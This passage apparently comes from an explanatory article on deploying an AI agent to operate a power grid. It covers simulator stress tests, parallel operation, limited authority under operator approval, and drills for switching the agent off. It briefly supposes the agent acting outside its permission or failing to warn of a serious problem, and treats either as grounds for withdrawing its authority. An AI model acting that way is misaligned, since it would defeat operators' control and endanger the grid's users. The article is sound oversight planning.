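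In step 2, the engineers repeat the difficult scenarios with nobody answering the agent's requests. The agent must then stay within safe limits or hand over to a fallback that doesn't need a person. Next they add late and wrong replies, such as approval of a harmful action or an order to switch the wrong substation. Suppose 100 scenarios produce 2 blackouts with correct replies, 4 with no reply and 15 with wrong ones. Wrong replies would then be the main weakness, and a simulator check on the operator's orders might help more than a better alarm. Real operators should also take the wrong-advice test at this stage, while their mistakes can't affect the grid.

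Parallel operation gives the agent live data but no control. Operators shouldn't see its proposals at first, so that their decisions provide an independent comparison. The trial should cover every season, because Lehna and colleagues' agents failed most often in winter. When the agent and an operator disagree, engineers can simulate both actions and try to find out why the agent made its choice, which is easier if the agent is a small decision tree they can read. Parallel operation can't reveal compounding errors, however, because the operator's actions determine the next situation.

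An agent with limited authority starts with actions that are easy to reverse, and an operator approves each one. If this goes well, the company can let the agent carry out certain actions without approval, for example in one region and only while every line is well below its limit. Operators should keep running some shifts without the agent, to maintain their skills and to show whether they still have them.

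The company needs to set the conditions for withdrawing authority before it grants any, because they will be harder to agree on once people depend on the agent. The agent should lose its authority if it acts outside its permission, fails to warn of a serious problem, or raises more alarms than operators can handle. It should also lose its authority if operators' results under manual control clearly worsen, even if the agent is performing well. A new version of the agent or a major change to the grid should send it back to step 1, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

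Providers of high-risk systems in the EU must maintain a monitoring system and plan after the product goes on the market, according to the law firm Steptoe, and these conditions could form part of that plan. The company should also practise withdrawal during normal operation by switching the agent off at short notice. If operators can't run the grid safely for the rest of that shift, withdrawing the agent in an emergency would be unsafe.
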